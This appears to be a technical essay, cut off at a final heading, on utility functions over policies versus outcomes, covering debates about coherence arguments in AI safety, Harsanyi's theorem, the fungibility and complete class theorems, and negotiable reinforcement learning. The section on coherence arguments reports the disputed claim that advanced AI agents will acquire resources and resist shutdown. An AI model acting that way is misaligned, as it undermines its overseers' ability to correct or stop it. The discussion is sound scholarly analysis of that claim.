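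Longer histories seem to solve this problem, since the weather is likely to change over several days. Suppose a two-day history has utility 1 if the courier uses the same vehicle on both days and 0 otherwise. This produces the order the employer wanted. Air/air and road/road have expected utility 1, while air/road and road/air have expected utility 0.5, because half the time the weather differs between the two days and the vehicle changes with it.

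It fails once the courier has a memory. She can choose her first vehicle by the weather and then repeat it on the second day. Every history she produces has utility 1, even though the client still has to look at the sky on the first morning. No utility function over two-day histories fixes this. Consider four policies: always fly, always drive, fly on both days if the first is clear and drive on both if it is stormy, and the reverse. The expected utilities of the first two must add up to the same total as those of the last two, because choosing between the first two by a fair coin toss gives every history the same probability as choosing between the last two that way. But the employer again wants the first total to be 2 and the second to be 0.

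When the sets of policies and histories are finite, U is the expectation of some utility u over histories if and only if any two lotteries over policies that produce the same probability distribution over histories also have the same expected U. This condition is necessary because the expectation of u depends only on the probabilities of histories. It is sufficient because finding u means solving one linear equation for each policy, which sets the expected value of u under that policy equal to the policy's U. These equations conflict only if some weighted combination of them has zero on the u side and a nonzero number on the U side, and every such combination corresponds to a pair of lotteries that violates the condition. The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms for lotteries over policies do not include this condition, so anyone who wants it has to argue for it separately.

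### What coherence was supposed to show

The freedom to choose u after seeing the policy is central to a long dispute in AI safety over *coherence arguments*. In Thornley's reconstruction, these arguments begin with the claim that an agent that we cannot represent as maximising expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse, by its own preferences, than others available to it. The next premise is that sufficiently advanced AI agents will not do this, and the conclusion is that they will look like expected-utility maximisers. Authors typically then infer that such agents will appear goal-directed, acquire resources and resist being shut down.

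Shah accepts that we can represent these agents as maximisers but denies that anything about their goals follows. A robot that only twitches maximises a utility function that assigns 1 to exactly those twitches. An agent that always picks the option labelled "A" also maximises some utility function. Neither seems to be pursuing a goal, and there is no obvious way to exploit either. Shah adds that such an agent could be intelligent, if one part of it predicted the future accurately but had no effect on its actions.

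The same reasoning weakens the common warning that a slightly wrong utility function leads to disaster. If a utility function gives 1 to some histories and 0 to the rest, a small error might give 1 to a history in which somebody needlessly stubs a toe, which is not a catastrophe. The warning is more plausible when the utility function is wrong about some broad feature of the world and the agent pursues that utility across many situations, but Shah points out that this already assumes a goal-directed agent.

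Shah's conclusion is about what the axioms logically imply, and it leaves open whether people will build goal-directed agents. Shah agrees that nobody would build the twitching robot. But an argument that agents will be goal-directed then rests on facts about what people build, which the axioms don't supply. On a charitable reading, coherence arguments claim that if an agent already has goals that it pursues under uncertainty, it should pursue them by maximising expected utility. Shah's objection does not apply to that claim.

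### States and trajectories

Richard Ngo largely sided with Shah in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019). Ngo observed that the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms concern hypothetical preferences at a single moment, between lotteries with known probabilities. But claims about how an advanced agent will look to observers concern the actions it takes over time with imperfect information. To derive such claims from the axioms, one has to specify what the agent's preferences are about.

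Ngo considered defining utility over states of the world at one instant and over whole trajectories. Suppose a traveller pays $50 to go from San Francisco to San Jose, $50 to go from there to Berkeley, and $50 to return to San Francisco. If she cares only about where she is and how much money she has, she has paid $150 for nothing. If she cares about the whole trip, she may have enjoyed it.

Preferences over states are too restrictive to represent some goals. Someone may want at least one person to read her book every year for a thousand years, but the state of the world in the final year may not show whether this happened, because records can disappear or be false. Preferences over trajectories don't rule out any behaviour, because some preference always makes the observed trajectory the best one. Ngo argued that even preferences over states cannot rule out any behaviour by themselves, because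 an agent that is indifferent between all states may do anything. Ngo later added that the two definitions might not be useful, but stood by the broad argument.

An observer who sees the courier fly on one clear morning learns one entry in her policy. A complete record of her behaviour in every kind of weather gives the whole policy, but Shah's recipe can still supply a utility over histories that makes it optimal. To show that her preferences fit no such utility, as with the same-vehicle ranking, we must also learn how she ranks the policies she does not follow. This is hard to learn from behaviour, because an agent that follows one policy never has to reveal how it ranks the others.

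### Simpler utilities and better predictions

If every behaviour fits some utility function, one might count only the functions that help predict the behaviour, as Fernandez (2019) proposed in a comment on Shah's argument. A program that predicts the twitching robot could print "twitch" over and over. Another could model the whole world, work out the consequences of every possible movement, and pick the movement that maximises a utility for twitching in exactly this way. The second program would be much longer and predict no better. For Fernandez, a system is goal-directed when the best way to predict it is to model it as a maximiser, which is true of a chess program but not of a bottle cap.

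Shah replied that this test may measure the observer's ignorance. Many people without technical knowledge predict their laptops best by assuming the laptops want something, but they have no reason to fear that the laptops will take over the world. Fernandez had partly anticipated the problem by offering a second version of the test, based on the length of the shortest predictive program instead of the observer's convenience. For any two programming languages, that length differs by at most a fixed amount.

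*Consequentialists* develops a similar idea by giving more weight to simpler utility functions. A rock maximises a utility function that rewards doing exactly what a rock does, but it makes no use of a hundred-dollar bill left on top of it. Almost any agent could use the money to get more of what it wants. On this view, the rock isn't an agent because no simple utility function predicts its behaviour well. The essay concedes that someone has to decide what counts as simple, and compares this to choosing a programming language in Solomonoff induction, a theoretical prediction method that gives shorter programs more weight.

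Preferring simpler utilities rules out many of the strangest ones, but it cannot always distinguish a goal from a rule. The rule "fly when it is clear and drive when it storms" is at least as short as a utility over deliveries, and both make air/road optimal with the old aircraft. The axioms don't favour either one, but a test in a changed environment can distinguish them. If a new aircraft made flights in storms reliable, a courier with the delivery utility would start flying through storms, while a courier following the rule would keep driving.

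### Incoherence inside the agent

Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, raised two objections to Shah's reasoning. First, coherence arguments can matter without making any behaviour impossible, because they may still make some behaviour more likely. Second, coherence concerns an agent's behaviour together with its actual preferences and beliefs, so an outsider's ability to invent a utility function that fits the behaviour doesn't show that the agent is coherent.

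Grace illustrates the second point with an assistant program that manages a gym membership. The program offers to pay $5 a week for a basic membership, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. It now pays $6 for a membership whose extra classes its user cannot attend. The program may have preferred to make exactly those three purchases. But if it chooses by weighing money against gym access, and gives them different weights in different comparisons, then it has a reason, by its own standards, to change how it makes these choices.

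Two parked cars illustrate the same point. In the first, a couple are happily sitting and talking. In the second, one person wants to drive to the mountains, their partner wants to drive to the sea, and neither will give way. Both cars are stationary, but anyone who knew what was happening inside would expect the second to move once the couple settled their quarrel. Similarly, if the twitching robot has conflicting preferences and the means to revise them, it may stop twitching.

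Grace describes three ways such pressure could operate. An agent could revise its own preferences, the people or processes that produce it could correct it, or more coherent agents could outcompete it. She expects these changes to make agents more goal-directed on average, because an agent that works for a result one day and against it the next wastes much of its effort. If an agent values a red ball at between ten and fifteen blue ones, revision is more likely to settle the value at twelve than to give the agent an unrelated new desire.

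Grace acknowledges that this is a conjecture about typical revisions. The strength of the pressure is unknown, and humans still violate the independence axiom in well-known cases after hundreds of thousands of years of biological and cultural evolution. It is also unclear whether the argument applies to an agent with nothing inside it that resembles a preference.

Ngo replied to Grace that it is hard to define preferences without referring to behaviour. Grace herself suggests in a footnote that a preference might be something that tends to favour certain outcomes across many circumstances. If we have to infer preferences from behaviour, Shah's recipe can supply them for any agent. Ngo's reply is strongest when behaviour is the only evidence. Someone who could read the weights the assistant program gives to money and gym access would have independent evidence that they conflict.

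### Completeness and the missing theorem

Thornley disputes an earlier step that Shah did not challenge. Authors often cite "coherence theorems" for the claim that agents who do not maximise expected utility will choose dominated strategies, meaning ones that are worse in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Thornley examines the theorems they cite and does not find this claim in any of them. The von Neumann-Morgenstern and Savage theorems derive a utility function from axioms and do not refer to dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments show how an agent can accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain its degrees of belief, not its preferences.

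The complete class theorem, which is about policies, comes closest. Under this theorem, no other policy dominates a given policy if and only if the given policy maximises expected utility for some probability distribution that gives every possible circumstance a positive probability. For example, the courier's three states have utilities of 1 for on time, 0.6 for late and 0 for lost. Air/road does better than road/road in clear weather and equally well in storms, so it dominates road/road. Air/air dominates road/air in the same way. Neither of the remaining policies dominates the other. Air/air is best if a flight in a storm has more than a 0.6 chance of arriving, and air/road is best if the chance is lower.

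This restriction rules out two of the four policies whatever the courier believes about the weather, but only if we hold the utilities of the deliveries fixed. Shah's recipe makes road/air optimal only by replacing those utilities with others. Thornley's separate objection is that the theorem also assumes complete and transitive preferences, so it cannot show that an agent must have complete preferences to avoid domination.

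Thornley illustrates how preferences might be incomplete with a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. An agent may have no preference between them, and adding a dollar to the egg may not change that. If she were indifferent, the dollar would make her prefer the egg, so she instead has a *preferential gap*. She still has to choose something, but choosing arbitrarily doesn't make her indifferent.

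The usual attempt to exploit her starts by letting her take the egg now or go on to choose between the album and the egg minus a dollar. She has no preference between the egg and the album, so she might go on. She also has no preference between the album and the egg minus a dollar, so she might then choose the egg minus a dollar. That leaves her strictly worse off than if she had taken the egg at the start.

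She doesn't have to do this. Thornley proposes that she never choose an option that is strictly worse than one she has already turned down. Under this rule, she takes the album if she goes on to the second choice. Thornley argues that the rule never requires her to act against a preference if her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what choices are coming, and she can reason backwards from them. The rule protects her against every money pump for completeness. It is a policy in the full sense, because what she does at the second step depends on what she turned down at the first.

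Shah's claim that any behaviour maximises some utility is compatible with Thornley's claim that agents with incomplete preferences cannot be expected-utility maximisers, because Shah's claim is about choices and Thornley's is about preferences. Suppose we assign utility 1 to taking the egg at once, 1 to going on and taking the album, and 0 to ending up with the cheaper egg. Everything the agent does is then optimal. But this assignment implies that she is indifferent between the egg and the album, which she isn't, and that adding a dollar to either would make her prefer it. No assignment of numbers can represent her preferential gap, because any two numbers are either equal or unequal.

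Defenders of coherence arguments object that they use "coherence theorem" more loosely, for any result showing that we can view an agent as coherent in a certain respect if it avoids a certain kind of loss. The complete class theorem qualifies under that usage. The name matters less than the assumptions of each result, and Thornley's point that completeness needs its own argument holds under either usage.

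### Whether outcomes matter

More recent discussion of Shah's essay has separated two premises that are often conflated in coherence arguments. The first is that the agent cares about future outcomes. The second is that an agent that cares about future outcomes, and is good at achieving them, will behave in the ways that AI safety researchers worry about. Some defenders reply that the first premise holds because developers reward AI systems for results, but this argument needs evidence about training.

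johnswentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, builds the first premise into the setting. Each action in each state leads to one definite next state, and the agent's values are about the state at some final time. In a setting like this, consistency has consequences that it lacks for whole histories. Suppose a van can end the day at home or at the office from either of two depots, and all else about the two final states is the same. If its driver ends at home when she starts from one depot and at the office when she starts from the other, no utility over final states can make both choices strictly best. A utility over histories can, because the histories begin at different depots.

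The premise would be false in a classroom stock market where some students don't care how much play money they end up with, but love to push share prices to numbers they find funny. These students would pass up obvious profits and could still satisfy their own preferences perfectly. One answer is that they would soon run out of money, and the players who want to make money would then set the prices. That is plausible, but it doesn't show that the first group's preferences were inconsistent. They would lose influence because the game gives more of it to players with more money, whether or not those players want to be rich.

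## Harsanyi's theorem applied to policies

The von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms let an employer assign any numbers to the courier's four policies. Those numbers come from a utility over outcomes only if she is also indifferent between any two draws with the same probability distribution over outcomes. In the 1950s the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about groups of people that uses a condition of the same form, and the theorem carries over to policies.

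### The theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, asked how the preferences of a group relate to those of its members. Suppose there are m people and a finite set of outcomes. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the four axioms, so person i has a utility function uᵢ. The group's preferences also satisfy them, so the group has a utility function u_G. The last assumption, *Pareto indifference*, is that whenever every member is indifferent between two lotteries, the group is too. Then there are constants c₀, c₁, …, cₘ such that, for every outcome A,

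u_G(A) = c₀ + c₁u₁(A) + … + cₘuₘ(A).

The group therefore ranks lotteries by a weighted sum of its members' expected utilities. Hänni suggests that such a group might be, for example, the European Union acting for its member states, a person deciding for her future selves, or a person torn between several moral theories.

The sum can look as if it came from nowhere. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, trace it to a single comparison, which a simplified version of their example shows. Ann and Bob each like bananas best and coconuts least. One coin toss gives both of them bananas on heads and both of them coconuts on tails. Another gives Ann the banana and Bob the coconut on heads, and the reverse on tails. Ann has an even chance of a banana either way, and so does Bob, so the group must be indifferent between the tosses. It follows that

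u_G(both) + u_G(neither) = u_G(only Ann) + u_G(only Bob).

If "neither" has utility 0, giving both of them bananas is worth exactly as much as giving Ann one plus giving Bob one. (Critics who care about fairness reject this step, because Ann and Bob always end up equal under one toss and never under the other.)

### Hänni's proof

Hänni again treats utilities and lotteries as lists of n numbers, one for each outcome, so the expected utility of a lottery μ is u · μ. Let **1** be the list (1, 1, …, 1). The theorem holds if u_G is a linear combination of **1**, u₁, …, uₘ.

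Any list can be split into a combination of these and a remainder w that is perpendicular to all of them, so that w · **1** = 0 and w · uᵢ = 0 for every person i. The proof shows that u_G has no remainder. Take the lottery μ that gives every outcome probability 1/n, and let ν = μ + εw, with ε positive but small enough that no entry becomes negative. The entries of ν still add up to 1, because those of w add up to 0, so ν is a lottery too. For each person,

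uᵢ · ν = uᵢ · μ + ε(uᵢ · w) = uᵢ · μ.

Everyone is indifferent between μ and ν, so by Pareto indifference the group is too, which means u_G · w = 0. But the rest of u_G is perpendicular to w, so u_G · w equals w · w, the sum of the squares of w's entries. Since this sum is zero, every entry of w is zero.

In the fruit example, with the outcomes ordered as both, only Ann, only Bob, neither, Ann's utilities are (1, 1, 0, 0) and Bob's are (1, 0, 1, 0). The only lists perpendicular to these and to **1** are multiples of (1, −1, −1, 1). A group whose utility had a remainder in that direction would care about moving probability from the two unequal outcomes to the two equal ones, although neither Ann nor Bob does.

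### What fixes the weights

Pareto indifference allows negative weights. As Hänni points out, a group that ranks everything by minus the sum of its members' utilities satisfies it. If the group must weakly prefer ν to μ whenever every member does, the weights can all be nonnegative. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk use an even stronger principle, under which the group strictly prefers ν to μ if every member weakly prefers it and at least one strictly does. Harsanyi suggested a version of this principle in a 1955 footnote.

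AlexMennen's essay *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* starts from assumptions that are perhaps easier to accept. It assumes that the group strictly prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, and that there are options C and D such that everyone strictly prefers C to D. If everyone is indifferent between A and B, we can mix a small chance of C into A and the same chance of D into B. Everyone then strictly prefers the mixture with A, so the group does too, however small the chance is. By continuity, the group cannot strictly prefer B to A. The same argument with A and B exchanged shows that it cannot strictly prefer A to B, so the group is also indifferent, as Pareto indifference requires.

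None of these versions determines how large the weights are. Each person's utility scale has an arbitrary unit, so rescaling the utilities can make every weight 1. It is then unclear what the sum measures. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that the philosopher John Broome calls this the standard objection to Harsanyi's case for utilitarianism, since utilitarians want to add up well-being and the utilities may not measure it. The objection does not arise when the theorem is applied to policies, because the numbers being added are probabilities, which already share a scale.

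### From people to outcomes

Harsanyi's theorem is about people, so the application to policies that follows is a derivation from it and not part of Harsanyi's own claim.

In this example, a parcel can arrive on time, arrive late or get lost, and there is one person for each outcome, who wants that outcome and cares only about it. These people evaluate the courier's policies and draws between those policies. Person j's utility for a policy π is the probability that π produces her favourite outcome Aⱼ, pⱼ(π) = D(π)(Aⱼ). She ranks draws by the expected value of this utility, so her preferences satisfy the axioms.

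The employer takes the place of the group. Her policy utility U also satisfies the axioms. Pareto indifference now means that if two draws between policies give every outcome the same probability, she is indifferent between them. If she accepts that, Harsanyi's theorem gives

U(π) = c₀ + Σⱼ cⱼ pⱼ(π).

The probabilities pⱼ(π) add up to 1, so c₀ is the same as Σⱼ c₀ pⱼ(π), and therefore

U(π) = Σⱼ (c₀ + cⱼ) pⱼ(π).

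This is the expected utility of the outcome under D(π), where outcome Aⱼ has utility c₀ + cⱼ. The linear equations for the employer's utilities led to the same conclusion.

For the courier, each imaginary person's utilities are one column of the original table of outcome probabilities. With the policies in the order air/road, air/air, road/road, road/air, the person who wants the parcel on time has the list (0.5, 0.6, 0, 0.1). Only multiples of (1, −1, −1, 1) are perpendicular to all three people's lists. For the list above, 0.5 − 0.6 − 0 + 0.1 = 0. A policy utility is therefore an expected outcome utility exactly when air/road and road/air have the same total utility as air/air and road/road, which is the equation that the courier's coin tosses gave. V satisfies it, since 0.8 + 0.4 = 0.6 + 0.6. The employer's utilities of 0.7, 0.4, 1 and 0 do not, since 0.7 + 0 is not 0.4 + 1, and neither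 does the same-vehicle ranking.

Hänni's projection also shows how badly a ranking fails to fit an outcome utility. It splits the employer's numbers (0.7, 0.4, 1, 0) into an expected outcome utility, (0.875, 0.225, 0.825, 0.175), and a remainder, (−0.175, 0.175, 0.175, −0.175), that no utility over outcomes can account for. The first part comes from valuing an on-time parcel at 0.925, a late one at 0.825 and a lost one at −0.825. If all four policies count equally, no other outcome utility comes closer to her numbers in squared error. But it ranks air/road above road/road, while she clearly prefers road/road. An engineer who fitted a utility over deliveries to her answers would therefore get her favourite policy wrong.

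The stronger Pareto conditions add nothing here. They apply when every imaginary person is at least as well off under one draw as under another, but the probabilities of the outcomes add up to 1, so no person can gain unless another loses. The theorem therefore allows a lost parcel to have a utility of −1,000. This is an ordinary utility for a bad outcome, whereas a negative weight on a person would be sinister, because it would mean that the group wants her to do badly.

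Harsanyi's theorem does not settle whether the employer should accept the Pareto principle. Harsanyi later called the principle the "individualism postulate", because it excludes any interests of a state that are not interests of its people. Applied to policies, it excludes any interest in how the courier behaves beyond what her behaviour produces. Hänni doubts that the postulate holds for every group, since some groups may have preferences that they do not hold on behalf of their members. An employer who values a courier's predictability for its own sake could likewise say that she does not prefer policies only for their consequences. The theorem identifies the equation that her preferences violate, but gives her no reason to abandon them.

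### The fungibility theorem

Harsanyi's theorem applies only to a group, or an employer, whose preferences already satisfy the axioms. Stuart Armstrong described a related theorem that does not assume this, and Nisan restated it in *A fungibility theorem* (2013). Nisan's example is someone who would rather be an astronaut than a mermaid, a dinosaur than an astronaut, and a mermaid than a dinosaur. To follow any utility function, she would have to act against at least one of these preferences. The von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem applies only to people who satisfy the axioms, so it gives her no reason to adopt a utility function.

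A person may want more of several things, such as her own welfare, her family's welfare and the survival of civilisation. Let vᵢ(π) be the expected amount of the i-th of these if she follows policy π for the rest of her life. The theorem assumes that the set of policies is *convex*, meaning that for any policies π and σ and any probability λ, some policy scores λvᵢ(π) + (1−λ)vᵢ(σ) on every value i. This holds if she can use a random draw today to choose which policy to follow. A policy is a *Pareto optimum* if no other policy scores at least as high on every value and higher on at least one. The theorem is that every Pareto optimum maximises c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + … + cₙvₙ for some nonnegative weights, not all zero.

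The theorem depends on being able to mix policies. Suppose there are two values, and three policies score (4, 0), (0, 4) and (1.5, 1.5) on them. Without mixing, (1.5, 1.5) is a Pareto optimum, because each of the other policies is worse than it on one value. But no weights select it. With weights c₁ and c₂, the policy that specialises in the more heavily weighted value has a weighted sum of at least 2(c₁ + c₂), against 1.5(c₁ + c₂) for the compromise. With mixing, the compromise is not a Pareto optimum, because an even mixture of the two specialised policies scores (2, 2), which is better on both values. If the compromise had scored (2.5, 2.5), no mixture would have dominated it, and equal weights would have selected it.

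The proof is geometric. Each policy's scores are plotted as a point, and because policies can be mixed, the points fill a convex region, with no dents. The points that would be better than a Pareto optimum on every value all lie outside this region, so a straight line (or, with more than two values, a flat surface) through the optimum separates them from it. The weights give the direction perpendicular to that line. No weight can be negative, because a large enough gain on that value would then carry a better point across the line.

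The converse, that any policy maximising a weighted sum is Pareto optimal, can fail when a weight is zero. With weights of 1 and 0, a policy that scores (4, 0) ties for best with one that scores (4, 3), although the second dominates it. Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, state a version of the theorem for an agent that serves two people, and claim that a policy is Pareto optimal if and only if it maximises some sum with nonnegative weights. Under their definition of Pareto optimality, the "if" half fails in such cases. It holds if both weights must be positive. When every policy is a mixture of finitely many policies, every Pareto optimal policy also maximises some sum with positive weights.

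Nisan's fungibility theorem has weaker assumptions than Harsanyi's theorem, and also a weaker conclusion. Harsanyi's theorem gives one set of weights that reproduces the group's whole ranking of lotteries, whereas the fungibility theorem gives weights for one optimal policy and does not describe how the agent ranks the others. For someone who already has a best policy in mind, Nisan reads the ratio of two weights as a price, such as the number of dollars she should be willing to give up for a particular hour of her time.

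The theorem also assumes that she wants to maximize the expectation of each value when nothing else is at stake. A commenter on Nisan's essay described a case where this goes wrong. A traveller survives for about as many days as the smaller of her supplies of food and water. She can have 1,000 units of food, 1,000 units of water, or 100 units of each. Tossing a coin between the first two gives her 500 units of each in expectation, which dominates taking 100 of each, but she will be dead in about a day. Someone pointed out in reply that food and water don't satisfy the assumption. If she had three units of water and no food, she would prefer three units of food for certain to an even chance of seven or none. She should list days of survival as the value instead. Participants then discussed whether more familiar lists of values, such as one's own happiness and everyone's average happiness,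 satisfy the assumption, and one conceded that they probably do not.

### Wei Dai's objection

Wei Dai objected that always choosing Pareto-optimal policies is not the same as maximising a weighted sum. A *decision procedure* takes a set of options and picks one of them. Even if every pick is Pareto-optimal, the weights that justify one pick may differ from those that justify the next.

The Nash bargaining solution, one of the procedures Wei Dai had in mind, is an example. It picks the option with the largest product of the two parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. Suppose each party gets 0 without a deal. If the menu consists of all mixtures of (4, 0) and (0, 4), the procedure picks (2, 2), which is optimal only if the weights are equal. If the menu consists of all mixtures of (8, 0) and (0, 4), it picks (4, 2), which is optimal only if the second party's score counts twice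 as much as the first's, so no fixed weights lead to both choices.

Nisan replied that an agent with a probability for each menu can choose its whole policy in advance, and should judge it by its expected scores. If the two menus are equally likely, the bargaining procedure averages (3, 2). Another policy takes (0, 4) from the first menu and (7, 0.5) from the second, and averages (3.5, 2.25). Both parties have higher expected scores under this policy, so the bargaining procedure was not Pareto optimal as a single policy. The better policy maximises a weighted sum of the two scores, with fixed weights of 1 and 2.

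Wei Dai answered that these weights depend on the prior, the probabilities the agent starts with. Different priors can lead to different weights even under the same bargaining rule, so no single weighted sum reproduces that rule. Nisan accepted part of this in an addendum. A policy that dominates the agent's existing one under its current beliefs may not have done so under its earlier beliefs, and the theorem does not specify which beliefs to use.

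Wei Dai also questioned the purpose of the weights. To find weights that lead to a fair bargain, the parties may first have to work out which bargains are possible and choose one. An expected-utility maximiser built with those weights would then repeat a calculation they had already done. Another commenter replied that the theorem shows only that such a maximiser could make the choice, not that anyone should build it. Nisan and Wei Dai eventually traced part of their disagreement to the difference between a policy that maximises a sum and an algorithm that computes the sum. An agent can follow such a policy without containing such an algorithm. This distinction favours Wei Dai on the main point, since Nisan's essay set out to give people a reason to become optimisers.

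Even with the right weights, a maximiser may miss the bargain that the parties wanted. On the menu between (4, 0) and (0, 4), equal weights make every mixture equally good, so the agent has no reason to prefer (2, 2). A commenter on AlexMennen's essay gave an extreme case in which one agent wants at least 90 per cent of the universe turned into paperclips, another wants the same amount turned into staples, and each would have a 30 per cent chance of winning a fight. Only a lottery leaves both better off than fighting, but no expected-utility maximiser strictly prefers a lottery to both of its prizes. The proposed solution was to toss a fair coin and then build a maximiser for the winner. This gives each agent a 50 per cent chance, but the agents had to choose the even odds themselves.

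### States of the world in place of people

The complete class theorem, which Abraham Wald first proved in the 1940s, has the same geometry. Here the agent trades off its results in different possible states of the world. Demski's *Complete Class* (2018) sets out the finite case. As in Thornley's discussion, the undominated policies, meaning those that no other policy or mixture of policies dominates, are the ones that maximise expected utility for some positive probabilities of the states.

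The proof draws the same separating line, and dividing the weights by their total turns them into probabilities. In Demski's example, a safe action is worth 2 in each of two states, and two other actions are worth (1, 10) and (10, 1). The safe action isn't best under any assignment of probabilities to the states. An even mixture of the other two is worth 5.5 in each state, so it beats the safe action in both. Here the scores are utilities and the weights are probabilities, the reverse of the case of the courier's employer.

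The complete class theorem is named for a weaker property. A class of policies is *complete* if every policy outside it has a Pareto improvement inside it, so an agent loses nothing by considering only that class. Demski prefers this argument to money pumps and Dutch books, which rely on imaginary exploiters. The theorem instead shows that an agent whose policy is outside the class has a better one available, by its own standards and in the decision it actually faces.

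Mixing requires draws with known probabilities, which is awkward in an argument meant to show that agents should have probabilities at all. Demski proposes to include the results of the draws in the description of each state, but only sketches how the proof would then go. Demski also warns that using one theorem for both a compromise between people and a compromise between possible worlds does not make them the same thing.

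### When the members disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's theorem and the derivation for policies both use a single outcome map, but people who share an agent may disagree about what its policies will lead to. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) asks which policies are Pareto optimal for two people when each evaluates a policy by her own utilities and beliefs.

In Critch's example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Each gets a utility of 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Alice thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the cake will look red to the robot and a 10 per cent chance that it will look green. Bob's probabilities are the reverse. Neither cares about the colour. Splitting the cake gives each a utility of 20. If the robot instead gives the whole cake to Alice when it looks red and to Bob when it looks green, which is in effect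 a bet on the colour, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot carry out this bet. With equal weights, giving the whole cake to either person scores 15 and splitting it scores 20, so the robot splits it whatever the colour. Critch shows that every other pair of weights leaves at least one person worse off than the bet does.

The general result describes how the weights have to move. Suppose Alice and Bob start with weights w₁ and w₂. After a series of observations, a Pareto-optimal policy weighs their expected utilities in the ratio

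w₁ × P₁(observations, given the actions) : w₂ × P₂(observations, given the actions),

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that each of them gave in advance to what the agent has now observed. Suppose the weights start equal, Alice forecasts rain with probability 0.9 and Bob with probability 0.3. If it rains, the ratio becomes 0.9 to 0.3, or 3:1 in Alice's favour. If it stays dry, it becomes 0.1 to 0.7, or 1:7. If both make the same forecast for a second day, independently of the first, two days of rain give 0.81 to 0.09, or 9:1. If their beliefs are the same, the two probabilities cancel and the weights never change, which is Harsanyi's case.

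Critch proves this by imagining a coin that decides, before anything happens, whether Alice's beliefs and utilities or Bob's are correct. It lands on Alice's side with probability w₁ and on Bob's with probability w₂. A policy is Pareto optimal for both when it is optimal for a single agent who is uncertain about the coin. As that agent makes observations, it revises its probability for each side by Bayes' rule. In *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) identify these revised probabilities with the shifting weights. They also built a simple agent of this kind and examined how it settles such bets in a small environment. The coin is only a device for the proof, and rain is no evidence that Alice's wishes matter more. Still, Critch speculates that a person who compromised between several outlooks in this way might feel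 that she was discovering the answer to a moral question.

Whether the joint ranking comes from a utility over outcomes depends on what counts as an outcome. Suppose the cake is in fact equally likely to look red or green. The bet then gives Alice and Bob each the cake half the time. So does the reverse policy, which gives Bob the cake if it looks red and Alice the cake if it looks green. The two policies produce the same lottery over who gets the cake, but Alice and Bob both value the bet at 27 and its reverse at 3. If outcomes are end results, the joint ranking violates Pareto indifference.

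If outcomes are whole histories, it does not. This is a short derivation from Critch's result. Let e₁(h), e₂(h) and e(h) be the probabilities that Alice's beliefs, Bob's beliefs and the real environment give to the observations in history h, given its actions. The policy multiplies all three by the same factor, so the joint value of a policy is its expectation, in the real environment, of

u(h) = [w₁e₁(h)u₁(h) + w₂e₂(h)u₂(h)] / e(h),

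provided e(h) is not zero for any history that Alice or Bob thinks possible. With equal weights, a red cake is worth 27 if Alice gets it all, 20 if they split it and 3 if Bob gets it all. A green cake has the same values with Alice and Bob exchanged. The utility function now depends on the colour, which neither of them cares about. Someone who inferred the robot's goals from its behaviour could easily conclude that it had a taste for giving red cakes to Alice.

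Critch acknowledges weaknesses in this arrangement. It requires Alice and Bob to know each other's beliefs and still disagree, but if Alice suspects that Bob has seen something she has not, she should learn from him before betting against him. Either of them may also gain by misreporting their beliefs or wishes. And Pareto optimality alone permits a robot that serves only Alice, so they still have to bargain over the initial weights. Critch and Russell expect contracts between people with different beliefs to contain hidden bets of this kind, and add that the parties must remain willing to honour the contract once the bets are settled. If the cake turns out to be red, for example, Bob gets nothing and would then rather have the robot split it.

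Demski finds the arrangement harsh, because people bet their influence over all later decisions, not just money. A person who is confidently wrong may end up with almost no say. Demski suggests real people would not bet so much, or would care enough about the losers to protect them.

### Rules that everyone follows

Harsanyi ranked something close to policies. From the 1970s on, he defended *rule utilitarianism*, the view that a person acts rightly by following the rule that would produce the highest expected social utility if everyone followed it. An act utilitarian instead chooses the act with the highest expected social utility, given what other people are likely to do.

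Act and rule utilitarianism can lead to very different outcomes in a village vote. Suppose ten villagers all want a new well, which would add 100 to the village's total utility. The proposal passes only if all ten vote, and voting lowers each voter's utility by 1. An act utilitarian who expects even one neighbour to stay at home also stays at home, because her vote would lower the total by 1 and achieve nothing. If all ten are act utilitarians who expect one another to stay at home, the total is 0, though none of them has made a mistake given what the others do. If everyone follows the rule "vote", the total is 100 − 10 = 90, so a rule utilitarian votes.

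The act utilitarian and the rule utilitarian can use the same social utility over the same outcomes, but they disagree about the outcome map. The act utilitarian evaluates a policy π by the lottery that results if she follows π and her neighbours do whatever they are going to do. The rule utilitarian uses the lottery that results if all ten villagers follow π. On Harsanyi's version, rule utilitarianism is still an expected outcome utility, with a map that covers everyone who follows the rule, although it can look like a direct preference for certain ways of behaving.

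This map treats random choices differently from the courier's map. If the village tosses one coin to decide whether everyone votes or everyone stays home, the expected total is 45, the average of 90 and 0. If each villager tosses her own coin, all ten vote only once in 1,024 times. The expected benefit is then about 0.1 and the expected cost is 5, so the expected total is about −4.9. "Toss your own coin" is a separate rule, not a mixture of the other two, so it can be worse than both.

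## Independence and the choice of whole plans

The courier's policies air/air and road/road are each worth 0.6, so a coin toss between them is also worth 0.6. But suppose flights disturb one village and lorries disturb another. Her employer might then prefer the toss to either policy, because it gives each village an even chance of quiet. No utility over deliveries and vehicles produces this preference, which also violates independence. Under independence, if the employer is indifferent between air/air and road/road, she should also be indifferent to replacing air/air with road/road in the toss. That replacement leaves road/road on both sides, so the original toss should be exactly as good as road/road.

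The usual argument for the independence axiom is that an agent that violates it will depart from its own plans, or accept a loss to avoid doing so. An agent that chooses one policy in advance and then follows it does neither. Decision theorists disagree about whether such an agent still has a reason to obey the axiom.

### Fairness and the coin toss

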